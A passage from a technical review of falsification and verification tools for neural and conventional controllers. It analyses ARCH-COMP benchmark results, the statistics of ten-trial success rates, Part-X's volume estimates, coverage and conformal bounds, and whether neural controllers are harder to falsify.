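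Whether a tool has missed a violation also depends on the model, as the single pendulum shows. Its controller must bring the pendulum's angle into the range 0 to 1 within half a second and keep it there until the end of the first second. Four tools proved that it does, using a model in which the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fifth, immrax, can only handle a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the controller violates the requirement. A falsification tool that found no violation would therefore be correct on the first model but would have missed one on the second.

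Reachability analysis cannot yet check most falsification results. CORA and JuliaReach could not decide whether a docking spacecraft keeps to its speed limit, and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes to prove a quadrotor controller correct. The reachability benchmarks mostly vary the starting state, whereas falsification tools usually search for an input signal that changes over time. The benchmarks also cover only feedforward networks, which have no memory of earlier inputs. This excludes SB1 to SB5 and the steam condenser.

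### The steam condenser

A recurrent neural network controls the steam condenser. The input is the steam flow rate, which may vary only between 3.99 and 4.01. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35.

In 2025, FReaK found a violation of this requirement under Instance 1 in all ten trials, after 45.1 simulations on average, and the validator confirmed every violation. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and no tool that ran the benchmark that year found a violation. Anyone who read only the 2026 results could conclude that the controller is safe.

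The two reports give the same input range, requirement and rules, and Khandait and colleagues state that the benchmarks did not change. FReaK's counterexamples therefore still hold. It is less clear whether the other tools missed them, because each team chooses its own parameterisation under Instance 1.

| Method | Signals searched under Instance 1 | Successes in 2025 | Successes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
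| FReaK | Evenly spaced control points, smooth or constant between them | 10 | did not enter |
| ConBO-LS | Evenly spaced control points, smooth between them | 0 | 0 (2025 result reused) |
| ForeSee | Constant segments | 0 | 0 |
| FalCAuN | 3.99, 4.00 or 4.01 at each second, straight lines between them | 0 | 0 |
| ARIsTEO, ATheNA | Settings inherited from S-TaLiRo | 0 each | 0 each |

The reports do not give the number of control points for FReaK, ConBO-LS or ForeSee on this model. The tools drew from the same range of flow rates but probably searched different sets of signals. An engineer who wants to know whether any permitted steam flow breaks the requirement would say the 2026 tools missed a violation, because one exists. But this does not show that their search algorithms are weak, because the signals the tools could produce may not include a violating one.

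Instance 2 would allow a fair comparison because every tool must use the same 20 constant segments. No tool found a violation there in either year, though FReaK has no result for it. So nobody has shown that this set of inputs contains a violation.

A few simulations might show whether the trials that found no violation under Instance 2 missed one. The competition collects each violating input, so someone could take FReaK's ten signals, replace each with its average over each of the 20 segments, and simulate the results. If even one still pushed the pressure out of range, all of those trials would be misses. If none did, the organisers could run FReaK on Instance 2, or give the other tools FReaK's control points.

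Blank cells in the results can be mistaken for failures. Khandait and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody ran uniform random sampling under Instance 1 on the steam condenser, the F-16 model, NNx or NNβ, but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list zero successes for all four in their comparison. These zeros are missing data, so they do not show that uniform random sampling would fail.

### What ten trials can show

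Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a tool's success rate. A tool that succeeds with probability p in each independent trial fails all ten with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 2.5% for p = 0.31. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to compute a confidence interval for a proportion, uses 2.5% as the cut-off at each end of a 95% interval. A result of 0 out of 10 is therefore compatible with any success rate up to about 31%.

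A tool that succeeds in ten trials out of ten could still have a true success rate as low as about 69%, so it might miss in almost a third of future trials. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. To show with the same confidence that its false-negative rate is below 5%, a tool would have to succeed in 72 trials in a row.

Ten trials are still enough to reveal large differences. On the steam condenser, FReaK's interval runs from 69% to 100% and every other tool's from 0% to 31%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Smaller differences can be due to chance. On the requirement that all five cars keep their distance, ARIsTEO succeeded in eight trials and ATheNA in three under Instance 2 in 2026. If the two tools were equally good and had 11 successes between them, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time.

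These calculations assume that the trials differ by chance, but FalCAuN's trials may not differ at all. Its mean and median numbers of simulations are both 448 on AT1, 501 on AT6a and 616 on AT6abc, as one would expect if the tool repeated the same run ten times. In that case, ten successes provide no more evidence than one of how the tool would perform with different settings or on a slightly different model.

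### A cost that includes the failures

The competition's mean leaves out failed trials. A fairer measure is the average number of simulations an engineer would need to reach the first success, restarting the tool after each failed trial.

Let s be the success rate, m the mean number of simulations in successful trials, and B the budget. On average, (1 − s)/s failed trials come before the first success, and each uses the whole budget. The expected cost is therefore:

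m + B × (1 − s)/s

The table applies this formula with a budget of 1,500. The AT6a results are from 2025 and the others from 2026.

| Requirement and tool | Successes out of ten | Mean over successes | Expected cost with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT6a, Instance 1: ARIsTEO | 5 | 24.4 | 1,524 |
| AT6a, Instance 1: uniform random | 10 | 74.4 | 74 |
| Five-car distance, Instance 2: ATheNA | 3 | 46.7 | 3,547 |
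| Five-car distance, Instance 2: ARIsTEO | 8 | 231.4 | 606 |

Including failures reverses both rankings. On AT6a, ARIsTEO is three times as fast as random sampling by the usual mean, but random sampling is about twenty times as fast when failures are included. On the cars, ATheNA appears five times as fast as ARIsTEO by the usual mean, but ARIsTEO is nearly six times as fast when failures are included.

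The formula has its own weakness, since it counts the full budget for every failure. ARIsTEO's five successes on AT6a took 122 simulations in total, so none can have needed more than 118. An engineer who restarted it after 118 simulations would expect to need about 142 in total. This is still almost double the number for random sampling, but far below the formula's 1,524. The best report would show how many trials had succeeded after each number of simulations up to the limit, so that readers could work out the expected total for any budget.

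If a tool fails all 10 trials, the formula gives no finite estimate of how many simulations it needs, but the confidence interval gives a lower limit. At the interval's highest success rate, 31%, the failed trials before the first success would use about 3,400 simulations on average. The tool might still succeed with more trials.

At least one entry in the results seems to follow a different rule. On CC4, a requirement for the last two of the five cars, ConBO-LS has one success under Instance 2, with a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500. If these figures covered only the successful run, they would be equal. They fit exactly if the success came at simulation 373 and the nine failures were each counted as 1,500. If so, this mean is not comparable with the others.

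### Flat scores and small targets

Tools miss some violations because the score does not guide the search, as with the flat scores of the gear-change requirements. An optimiser that relies on such a score finds a violation only if violating inputs are common enough to hit by chance.

In other cases the score guides the search toward violations, but very few inputs cause one. If one input in 10,000 violates a requirement, 1,500 random simulations will find no violation in about 86% of trials. A search guided by the score can do better if the score is accurate near the violating inputs. On AT1, the margin of violation is so small that a surrogate that underestimates the speed by 0.2% will predict no violation. ARIsTEO's surrogate is a linear model that predicts the next output from a few recent inputs and outputs, and the tool first fits it to a single simulation. Such a model cannot reproduce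 gear changes exactly, which may be why ARIsTEO found no violation of AT1 in any trial.

### When one signal hides another

A requirement that combines quantities with different units creates another problem. On AT6a, the score is the larger of two values: the engine's peak rpm minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's top speed in the first four seconds. The engine value can reach the thousands, while the speed value stays in the tens. This table uses invented inputs to show the effect.

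| Input | Engine peak | Top speed | Engine part | Speed part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 | 20 | 1,500 | 15 | 1,500 |
| B | 4,500 | 40 | 1,500 | −5 | 1,500 |
| C | 2,900 | 33 | −100 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3,050 | 36 | 50 | −1 | 50 |
| E | 2,990 | 36 | −10 | −1 | −1 |

Only E violates the requirement. A and B have the same score, even though B already takes the car past 35. D would violate the requirement if its engine peak were just 2% lower, yet it scores much worse than C. An optimiser that has reached C will therefore tend to reject D, although D may lie on the way to E.

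Rescaling the signals solves part of the problem. If an engineer divides engine speed by 5,000 and car speed by 100, C scores 0.02 and D scores 0.01, so the optimiser now ranks D ahead of C. But A and B still tie at 0.3, because the larger part alone still determines the score. Someone also has to tune the divisors.

ForeSee avoids comparing the two parts. Its score, QB-robustness, uses numbers for a chosen sequence of sub-formulas and true or false for the rest. On AT6a, for instance, a search could use a number only for the speed part and just check whether the engine stayed below 3,000. The speed part would then guide the search however large the engine part's values were.

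The best choice of sub-formulas varies from one requirement to another, so ForeSee searches for that as well:

1. It treats the requirement as a tree, with the whole formula at the top and the simple comparisons, such as "speed < 35", at the ends of the branches.
2. It follows a path down the tree, which determines the sub-formulas that will supply the number.
3. At the end of the path, the optimiser CMA-ES runs for ten generations and tries to violate the chosen sub-formulas.
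4. ForeSee records how well the path did and chooses the next one. A rule called UCB1 favours paths with good results but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

This method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It runs some simulations on unhelpful paths to avoid committing to a single path in advance.

Three requirements, AT6a, AT6b and AT6c, combine engine speed and car speed in this way, with different limits. The table gives the 2026 results under Instance 2 as the number of successes out of ten, followed by the mean over successful trials.

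| Requirement | Uniform random | ARIsTEO | ConBO-LS | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT6a | 10; 156.6 | 10; 269.9 | 10; 304.5 | 10; 108.2 |
| AT6b | 10; 472.2 | 4; 981.8 | 6; 782.2 | 10; 252.4 |
| AT6c | 10; 326.8 | 6; 568.3 | 9; 472.1 | 10; 149.4 |

Uniform random sampling never missed a violation, while ARIsTEO missed ten times out of 30 and ConBO-LS five times. Following a misleading score can therefore be worse than sampling at random, which ignores the score. ForeSee never missed a violation either, and it needed fewer simulations than random sampling in all three cases.

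These results are consistent with one signal hiding the other, but they do not prove it, because the tools also use different optimisers, ARIsTEO relies on a surrogate, and ConBO-LS shares its budget among ten requirements. A direct test would be to run ForeSee twice with the same optimiser, once with QB-robustness and once with the ordinary score.

ForeSee still misses violations when different scales are not the problem. AT2 limits only engine speed, and random sampling finds a violation within about 20 simulations on average, but ForeSee found none in three of ten trials in both years. All three parts of NNx concern the magnet's position, yet ForeSee missed the violation in every trial under Instance 2. An engineer could not have predicted from ForeSee's perfect record on AT6a, AT6b and AT6c that it would miss the neural controller's fault.

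## What a search that finds nothing tells us

Engineers often have only trials that found no violation, with no counterexample from another tool and no proof of safety. Such trials can't rule out a violation, but if the tool drew its inputs at random, they do limit how common violations can be.

### A bound from random sampling

The violation volume, p, is the fraction of the parameterised input space whose inputs violate the requirement. A uniform random draw misses every violating input with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest volume that is still compatible with n clean simulations at 95% confidence:

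(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,500 simulations with no failures, the limit is about 0.2%. The calculation uses no information about the controller, so it applies equally to a neural network and a conventional design. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million simulations, or about 35 days at one second each.

Random sampling found no violation of AT1, the speed limit of 120, in ten trials of 1,500 simulations each, which puts the violating share of the input space below about 0.02%. The same runs seem to have continued beyond the competition's cut-off. *Inside the Box*, a master's thesis (Khandait, 2022), reports matching results with 2,000 simulations per trial and still no violation of AT1. With 20,000 simulations in total, the upper bound falls to 0.015%.

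Yet full throttle with no braking brings the car's speed to 120.2, which violates AT1. The bound is still correct because the inputs that violate AT1 make up only a tiny part of the ten-dimensional input space.

### Small volume and small risk

A volume of 0.015% would be the chance of failure for a driver who picked every throttle and brake value at random. Real drivers behave differently. For example, someone joining a motorway may well hold the throttle down for 20 seconds. To put an upper bound on the failure rate in real use, an engineer would have to draw test inputs from a realistic model of driving and then apply the same formula.

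Even an upper limit on the real failure rate may not be reassuring. A limit of 0.2% allows one failure in 500 trips, or up to 2,000 a day for a fleet that makes a million trips a day.

The share of the search space that a violating region fills also shrinks quickly as the number of control points grows. Suppose a violation occurs whenever every control point lies in the upper half of its range. With ten control points, this region fills 1/1,024 of the space, or about 0.1%, and 1,500 random simulations would miss it 23% of the time. With the 20 control points of the steam condenser under Instance 2, it fills about one millionth of the space, and even 15,000 random simulations would have a 1.4% chance of finding a violation.

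The volume also depends on the input format. On AT52, the requirement against leaving second gear too early, random sampling needed an average of 4.1 simulations under Instance 1 and 74.1 under Instance 2, which suggests volumes of about 24% and 1.3%.

### Why the bound fails for guided search

The formula assumes that every draw has the same chance of success, whatever the earlier draws showed. An optimiser breaks this assumption by choosing inputs close to those with low scores. If it settles in an area without violations, another thousand simulations there reveal almost nothing about the rest of the space.

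The formula can then be far off, as it is for NNx, the magnet requirement with a narrow input range. In Khandait's thesis, random sampling found a violation of NNx under Instance 2 in all ten trials, after 712.7 simulations on average, so the volume is about 0.14%. ForeSee found no violation in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each. Applied to those 15,000 simulations, the formula would put the volume below 0.02%, a seventh of the estimate from random sampling. If the volume is 0.14%, the chance that 15,000 independent draws would all miss is less than one in a billion.

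A tool can avoid this problem by reserving part of its budget for uniform random sampling and applying the formula only to those simulations. If 150 of its 1,500 simulations are random and none of the 150 finds a violation, the formula gives a valid limit of 2%, which is much weaker than 0.2%.

### How Part-X works

Part-X estimates the violation volume while it searches. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, describe the procedure:

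1. Part-X cuts the box of permitted inputs in half along a randomly chosen dimension.
2. It simulates inputs in each piece. Some are spread across the piece, and Bayesian optimisation chooses the others where it expects the greatest improvement on the lowest score so far.
3. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores in each piece. This statistical model predicts a score for every input, with a margin of uncertainty. It matches the simulated scores exactly and becomes less certain further away from them.
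4. It labels a piece "satisfying" if even the low end of the predicted range stays above zero throughout, and "violating" if even the high end stays below zero. All other pieces remain undecided.
5. It cuts the undecided pieces again and repeats the process. It also runs some simulations in the labelled pieces and reopens them if the new scores cast doubt on the label.
6. It stops when it has spent the budget, or when every piece has a label or is too small to cut.

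*ARCH-COMP 2022* (Ernst, 2022) defines the volume estimate as the share of the input space where a chosen quantile of the score predicted by the fitted models is below zero. Fitting a separate model to each piece of the space helps when scores jump, because a single smooth model would blur the jumps.

The theory behind Part-X assumes that the score is bounded and is smooth within suitable pieces of the space. It also assumes that the first simulations in a piece yield a model that passes cross-validation. Finally, it assumes that the model's parameters, such as how quickly the score varies, are known, but in practice Part-X estimates them from the simulations.

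Pedrielli and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of a piece can have the wrong label. In the most favourable case, the mislabelled share is at most

(ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n

where n is the number of simulations in the piece and α is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With α = 0.05 and 20 simulations, the limit is about 50%, so up to half the piece could have the wrong label. Even with 2,000 simulations in one piece, it is about 1%. The simple bound for random sampling gives 0.15% for the same number of clean simulations.

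### A test in three dimensions

Part-X did well on a small problem. Pedrielli and colleagues tested whether an F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system keeps the aircraft above the ground for 15 seconds. They searched over three starting angles and repeated the search from several altitudes. At each altitude, they ran Part-X and random sampling 50 times each, with 5,000 simulations per run.

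From 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated a violation volume of 0.069%, and random sampling 0.068%. Part-X's interval was much narrower, at 0.067–0.070% compared with 0.055–0.081%.

With the aircraft starting at 2,338.4 feet, random sampling found no violations in 250,000 simulations, which put the violating share of the search space below 0.0012%. Part-X still found a violation, in which the aircraft hit the ground, in four of its 50 runs.

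The transmission model is much harder to divide up. Halving each of its ten dimensions once gives 1,024 pieces, compared with eight for three dimensions. At 20 simulations per piece, that would take more than 20,000 simulations, but Part-X was allowed 2,000 in the competition. Pedrielli and colleagues list higher dimensions as future work.

### The published intervals

The 2026 competition report gives Part-X's 95% intervals for the violation volume. All but the pacemaker's are identical to those in the 2022 report and in Khandait's thesis, so they come from runs at least four years old. Khandait and colleagues say they "refrain from an in-depth analysis of these results", as the 2022 report did.

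Random sampling allows an independent check if both methods searched the same inputs. The thesis gives one set-up for both, with seven throttle points and three brake points for the transmission under either format. The table below shows the volumes from random sampling as 95% intervals, calculated from the numbers of violations and simulations in the thesis.

| Requirement and format | Violations in random simulations | Volume from random sampling | Part-X's interval | Part-X's successful trials |
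|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, Instance 1 | 0 in 20,000 | below 0.015% | 0–0.07% | 10 of 10 |
| AT52, Instance 2 | 10 in 741 | 0.6–2.3% | 0–0% | 10 of 10 |
| AT54, Instance 2 | 10 in 479 | 1.0–3.6% | 0–7.7% | 10 of 10 |
| AT6a, Instance 2 | 10 in 1,566 | 0.3–1.1% | 5.8–19.4% | 10 of 10 |
| Five-car distance, Instance 2 | 7 in 10,298 | 0.03–0.14% | 0–0% | 10 of 10 |
| NN, Instance 1 | 10 in 386 | 1.2–4.4% | 48–88% | 10 of 10 |
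| NNx, Instance 2 | 10 in 7,127 | 0.07–0.24% | 0–1.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Steam condenser, Instance 1 | 0 in 20,000 | below 0.015% | 0–0% | 0 of 10 |
| Steam condenser, Instance 2 | 0 in 20,000 | below 0.015% | 0–0.0027% | 0 of 10 |

The AT52 interval for the volume of violating inputs runs from zero to zero, which is wrong. Part-X found a violation in every trial, and the validator confirmed all ten. Random sampling also found ten violations in 741 simulations, which would almost never happen if the violating inputs were only a few isolated points with zero volume. The five-car requirement shows the same pattern, with a smaller volume.

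On the neural magnet controller, the error goes the other way. Part-X's interval for NN implies that at least 48% of inputs violate the requirement, so random sampling should find a violation in about two simulations. It needed 38.6 on average, and Part-X itself needed 15.2. The 2026 report leaves random sampling's ten violations unconfirmed, but the 2022 validator confirmed all of them, so invalid counterexamples are an unlikely explanation.

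Nobody has published a reason for these errors, but some possible causes can be inferred from the method. One is the flat score of gear requirements such as AT52. If every simulated input in a piece has the same score, the standard formulas for a Gaussian process estimate the process's variance as zero. The model then predicts that score for the whole piece with complete certainty, and Part-X labels the piece "satisfying". If violations occupy 1.3% of the volume, 40 random inputs would all miss them 58% of the time.

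On AT6a, scores reach the thousands, but violations may score only just below zero. A model with an uncertainty of a few hundred could therefore misclassify many harmless inputs as violations.

Part-X's method of calculating intervals can also hide errors. In the F-16 experiment, Pedrielli and colleagues based the intervals on how much the estimates varied between runs, and the competition's intervals appear to be calculated the same way. If all ten runs estimate zero, the interval is zero to zero, however wrong the estimate is.

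A two-dimensional test function shows a milder version of this problem. Part-X estimated that Himmelblau's function, shifted down by 40, is below zero over an area of about 17.7. Sampling 150,000 random points gave about 17.0, with a random error of only about 0.1. Part-X's 50 runs gave estimates much closer to one another than to the random-sampling figure.

Part-X's interval of zero to zero for the steam condenser may be correct for the inputs it searched. FReaK found violations under Instance 1, but Part-X used smooth signals with 18 control points, which may not include FReaK's counterexamples. The interval would still mislead an engineer who took it as evidence that the controller is safe for every permitted steam flow.

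Under Instance 2, neither method found a violation. Part-X gives a tighter upper limit (0.0027%) than random sampling (0.015%), but its limit depends on the fitted models. Given the AT52 result, the random sampling limit is more trustworthy.

### What convergence proofs promise

Some random search methods provably find the lowest score eventually. With uniform sampling, the chance of missing every violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows if the violation volume p is above zero. A guided search has the same guarantee if each input has a fixed chance ε of being a uniform draw, because the chance of missing every violation is then at most (1 − εp)ⁿ.

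Nobody knows p, so we can't use the proof to work out how many simulations are enough. If p were one in 100,000, uniform sampling would need about 300,000 simulations for a 95% chance of success. A tool with a proof of convergence can therefore fail on every trial an engineer runs.

Proofs for more sophisticated methods may also assume impractical settings. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse input to escape a poor area. A "temperature" controls how often it does so. The classic convergence proofs require the temperature to fall in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. At that rate, the temperature reached after 1,500 steps would not halve until step 2.25 million. Practical searches cool much faster, so these proofs don't cover them.

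### What input-space coverage adds

Coverage measures describe which parts of the input space a search has tested. *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues, 2017) divides this space into equal cells and counts those that contain at least one simulated input. Its measure is the logarithm of this count divided by the logarithm of the total number of cells.

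Some researchers measure coverage of a system's inputs rather than its internal states, because a tester often can't observe those states and may waste time trying to reach ones the system can never enter. For neural controllers, others measure neuron coverage.

The logarithms keep the coverage score in a convenient range, but they can make coverage look far better than it is. Dividing each of the transmission's ten dimensions into quarters gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. A search with 1,500 simulations can reach at most 0.14% of them, yet its score can be as high as 53%.

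Adimoolam and colleagues prove that a search finds a counterexample after finitely many simulations under three conditions:

- The search keeps reaching new cells.
- The system's output and the quantities in the requirement change continuously.
- Some counterexample has a margin around it in which every behaviour also violates the requirement.

The cells must also be small enough, and how small depends on that margin. An engineer who has found no counterexample doesn't know the margin, so they can't use the proof to decide when to stop. The proof also doesn't apply where a tiny change in the input makes the output jump, as may happen at a gear change.

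Coverage is more useful for steering a search. Adimoolam and colleagues built a tool that favours poorly explored regions and regions with low scores, then starts local searches from the most promising inputs. On a difficult requirement for a car's powertrain, it found a violation with every random seed they tried. Pseudo-random sampling and the local optimiser CMA-ES each failed when used alone.

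Coverage can prove that a system meets its requirement only if an engineer knows a limit on how fast the score can change from one input to another. If the score can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, a simulation that scores 10 rules out violations within 5 units of its input. If such regions together cover the whole search space, the requirement holds for every input in it. For neural controllers with search spaces of ten or more dimensions, this could take far too many simulations, because a simulation that scores just above zero rules out violations only in a small region.

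### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the score's distribution. In its simplest form, an engineer draws n test inputs independently and simulates them. If the next input is drawn the same way, each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, apart from ties, so the new score falls below all the others with probability at most 1/(n + 1). After 1,500 simulations without a violation, the chance that the next one violates the requirement is at most about 0.07%.

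This figure is lower than the earlier 0.2% because it provides a weaker guarantee. It is an average over all the sets of 1,500 inputs that the engineer might have drawn, whereas the 0.2% limit applies to the violation volume itself and holds for at least 95% of those sets.

Conformal methods can also correct a surrogate. The engineer simulates fresh random inputs and records how far the surrogate overestimated each score. With 999 inputs, the 950th-smallest overestimate is the safety margin. For the next random input, the true score has at least a 95% chance of being no lower than the prediction minus this margin. A poor surrogate needs a large margin, but the guarantee still holds. This makes the method attractive for neural controllers, whose behaviour may not fit a Gaussian process.

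Pedrielli and colleagues describe an earlier falsification method that applies conformal regression to separate pieces of the input space. It estimates the highest and lowest scores in each piece, then decides whether to discard, keep or divide the piece. They point out that it does not estimate the score of individual inputs, and that the user has to supply the sampling distribution, which can affect the results.

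The guarantee covers new inputs from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply to an input that an optimiser picks because its predicted score is low. For example, when the F-16 started from 2,338.4 feet, the lowest score in 250,000 random simulations was +0.07. The chance that one more random simulation would score lower was at most one in 250,001, yet Part-X found an input that scored −0.04.

Retraining a neural controller changes its behaviour, so an engineer would need fresh simulations before making the same claim about the new version.

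Checking Part-X with fresh random simulations would also take little compute. On AT52, 300 of them would have had about a 98% chance of finding a violation, and a violation would have shown that the interval of zero to zero was suspect.

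## Whether neural controllers are harder to falsify

Researchers often say that falsification tools work less well on neural controllers than on conventional ones. In *CRII*, the public abstract for the FAICYS award, Gaaloul gives this as a reason for building a new tool. Song and colleagues concluded in 2022 that falsification "fails to handle several AI-enabled CPS". The usual evidence is a lower falsification rate on neural controllers.

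A low falsification rate can mean that the tool searches badly or that the controller seldom breaks the requirement. Suppose a conventional controller breaks it on 1% of inputs and a neural one on 0.01%. With 300 simulations per trial, uniform random sampling would find a violation in about 95% of trials on the conventional controller and 3% on the neural one. Random sampling ignores how a controller works, so it can't be badly suited to networks, and the rates differ only because the neural controller breaks the requirement less often.

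Suppose instead that both controllers fail on 1% of inputs, but the neural one produces misleading scores that steer a guided search away from the violations. The search might also succeed in 95% of trials on the other controller and 3% on the neural one. An engineer who saw only these rates could not distinguish this case, which calls for a better tool, from the first, which calls for no action.

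### How to separate a weak tool from a safe controller

A counterexample from another tool can prove that a search missed a violation. It does not show that the search misses more on neural controllers than on conventional ones. For that, researchers would need controllers that are equally easy to break by chance:

1. Take one plant, and build a conventional and a neural controller for it. Use the same input format for both.
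2. Simulate 10,000 random inputs on each controller and record the robustness scores.
3. Adjust the requirement's threshold separately for each controller until 20 of the 10,000 inputs violate it.
4. Run the guided tool on both and compare how many simulations it needs.
5. Repeat the test with several networks trained from different random starting weights.

After step 3, random sampling needs about 500 simulations on either controller. In adaptive cruise control, for instance, the conventional controller might have to keep 1 metre more than the safe distance, and a more cautious neural controller 3 metres more. If a guided tool then needed 100 simulations on the conventional controller and 400 on the neural one, it would need 80% fewer simulations than random sampling on the conventional controller but only 20% fewer on the neural one. A difference in safety between the controllers could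 not explain this gap, because the thresholds have removed that difference.

The adjusted thresholds are artificial, so the test would measure the tool's performance but not which controller is safer in use. None of the published comparisons below matches controllers in this way.

### Nine systems, four search algorithms

Song and colleagues ran the first broad comparison. They took nine Simulink models with built-in conventional controllers and trained 23 neural replacements by reinforcement learning. Each system had one hard safety requirement, such as keeping a safe distance for 50 seconds in cruise control.

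They tested Global Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES from the tool Breach, and simulated annealing and SOAR from the tool S-TaLiRo. SOAR restarts its search adaptively. Each algorithm ran 30 trials per controller, with up to 300 simulations per trial. The table adds up the four algorithms' successes, so the maximum per controller is 120. The abbreviations stand for the reinforcement learning algorithms that trained the networks. An asterisk marks a controller that failed on the first simulation of every trial.

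| System | Conventional | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 21 | DDPG 2, SAC 11, TD3 41 |
| Lane keeping | 111 | DDPG 0, PPO 117, SAC 118, A2C 119 |
| Automatic parking | 0 | DDPG 120*, TD3 120* |
| Chemical reactor | 118 | DDPG 0, PPO 0, TD3 0 |
| Rocket landing | 58 | DDPG 120* |
| Engine fuel control | 20 | DDPG 0, A2C 34, PPO 40 |
| Wind turbine | 80 | DDPG 0, PPO 0 |
| Steam condenser | 120* | DDPG 0, PPO 0, A2C 0 |
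| Water tank | 120 | DDPG 0, TD3 0 |

Algorithms found a violation in 60% of trials on conventional controllers, compared with 31% on neural ones. Most of this gap comes from controllers that no algorithm falsified, which were 12 of the 23 neural controllers but only one of the nine conventional ones. Among the remaining controllers, the rates were close, at 68% for conventional controllers and 64% for neural ones.

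The results also vary widely within a single system. In lane keeping, one neural controller never failed in 120 trials, while the other three failed in nearly all of theirs. Every algorithm needed fewer simulations to falsify those three than to falsify the conventional controller. Across all nine systems, nine neural controllers failed more often than their conventional counterparts and 14 failed less often. Whether a controller is neural therefore poorly predicts how easily a tool can falsify it.

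### What the comparison supports

Controllers that fail on the first simulation of every trial do not test a tool's ability to search. Excluding them and the controllers that no tool falsified leaves seven conventional and eight neural controllers. Among these, the success rates depend on the tool.

| Algorithm | Conventional | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Global Nelder-Mead (Breach) | 67% | 74% |
| CMA-ES (Breach) | 57% | 52% |
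| Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | 61% | 38% |
| SOAR (S-TaLiRo) | 67% | 38% |

Breach did about equally well on both kinds of controller, while S-TaLiRo did much worse on the neural ones. Some of S-TaLiRo's failures were certainly missed violations. On the engine controller trained with PPO, its two algorithms found no violations in 60 trials, while Breach's Global Nelder-Mead found one in all 30 of its trials, after 6.8 simulations on average.

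The same engine with its conventional controller gave the opposite result. S-TaLiRo succeeded in 20 of 60 trials and Breach in none. So each tool missed violations that the other found, and one of the two cases involved no neural network. Breach may have tried a kind of input early on that happens to cause violations with the trained engine controllers, or the two tools may have generated different signals.

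This comparison is seriously biased because it leaves out every controller whose violations all four algorithms missed. If the 12 unfalsified neural controllers have faults, the tools are much worse on networks than the table suggests.

Evidence suggests that some of the 12 really are safer. Before the falsification experiment, Song and colleagues ran 100 random inputs on every controller. On the condenser and the water tank, which account for five of the 12, the conventional controllers overshot their targets and broke the requirement, while the neural ones gave steady commands and did not. The researchers also trained many neural variants for each system and kept the best, whereas each conventional controller came with its model. This selection would tend to make the neural controllers safer.

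Song and colleagues shift between the two explanations. In the paper, they treat low falsification rates for neural controllers as a weakness of the tools, but count low rates for hybrid controllers, which combine a conventional and a neural controller, as good performance. On the companion web page, *RQ2*, they treat the reactor's zero rates as a sign of good neural controllers, but also suggest that neural controllers create more local minima, where a search can get stuck.

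On the reactor, 90 of 120 trials found a violation when a hybrid controller switched at random between the conventional and neural versions every second. Only one did when the hybrid averaged the two commands instead. The switching result shows that the reactor itself doesn't prevent the tools from finding violations. This makes it more plausible that the neural controller is safer here, but doesn't prove it.

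In the experiment, each of the four search algorithms failed completely on at least one controller that another algorithm falsified, so an engineer should not rely on just one. The results don't show that falsification in general works less well on neural controllers.

### Three systems under one tool

Yusuf and Gaaloul revisited the question in October 2025. They compared the structure of eight of these systems, each in a conventional and an AI-enabled version, and tested three of them with S-TaLiRo. The three systems had eight requirements: three for the engine, four for the wind turbine and one for the condenser. The tool used simulated annealing, with 30 runs per requirement and up to 300 simulations per run. The AI-enabled versions used networks trained with DDPG.

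S-TaLiRo found violations in an average of 26.25 of 30 runs on the conventional versions and 18.25 on the AI-enabled ones. According to the paper's text, it falsified seven of the eight requirements on the conventional versions and five on the AI-enabled ones, but a table gives eight and six.

The averages fit the text better and show where the gap lies. An average of 26.25 over eight requirements means 210 successful runs, which equals 30 successes on each of seven requirements. The AI-enabled average means 146 successful runs, four short of the maximum for five requirements. The condenser accounts for those four, since the paper reports 26 successes for it with DDPG.

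If this reading is right, S-TaLiRo's success rate on the requirements it could falsify at all was 100% for the conventional versions and 97% for the AI-enabled ones. Nearly the whole gap comes from two additional requirements that it never falsified on the AI-enabled versions. Those versions may meet the two requirements, in which case there was no violation for the tool to find.

A second experiment covered only the condenser, using networks trained with four algorithms. The table compares the results with those of Song and colleagues for the same tool, search algorithm and budget.

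| Condenser controller | Successes out of 30, Song and colleagues | Successes out of 30, Yusuf and Gaaloul | Average time, Yusuf and Gaaloul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 30 | 30 | 0.2 s |
| A2C | 0 | 29 | 70.2 s |
| DDPG | 0 | 26 | 59.4 s |
| TD3 | not tested | 25 | 80.4 s |
| PPO | 0 | 24 | 85.6 s |

Yusuf and Gaaloul highlight that falsification took an average of 73.9 seconds for the neural controllers and 0.2 seconds for the conventional one. But in Song and colleagues' experiment, the conventional condenser controller failed on the first input every time, and a single simulation of it also took 0.2 seconds. The neural controllers are therefore being compared with a case that needed no search, which would make any tool look slow on them.

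The jump from zero successes to between 24 and 29 may be due to a stricter requirement. In the earlier study, the pressure could deviate by 0.5 in either direction, a band 1 unit wide. Yusuf and Gaaloul required it to stay between 87 and 87.5, a band half as wide. Retrained networks or different input settings could also have contributed. If the narrower band is the main reason, the earlier zeros came from a lenient requirement, and S-TaLiRo has no general difficulty with these networks.

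### Larger models are not always harder to break

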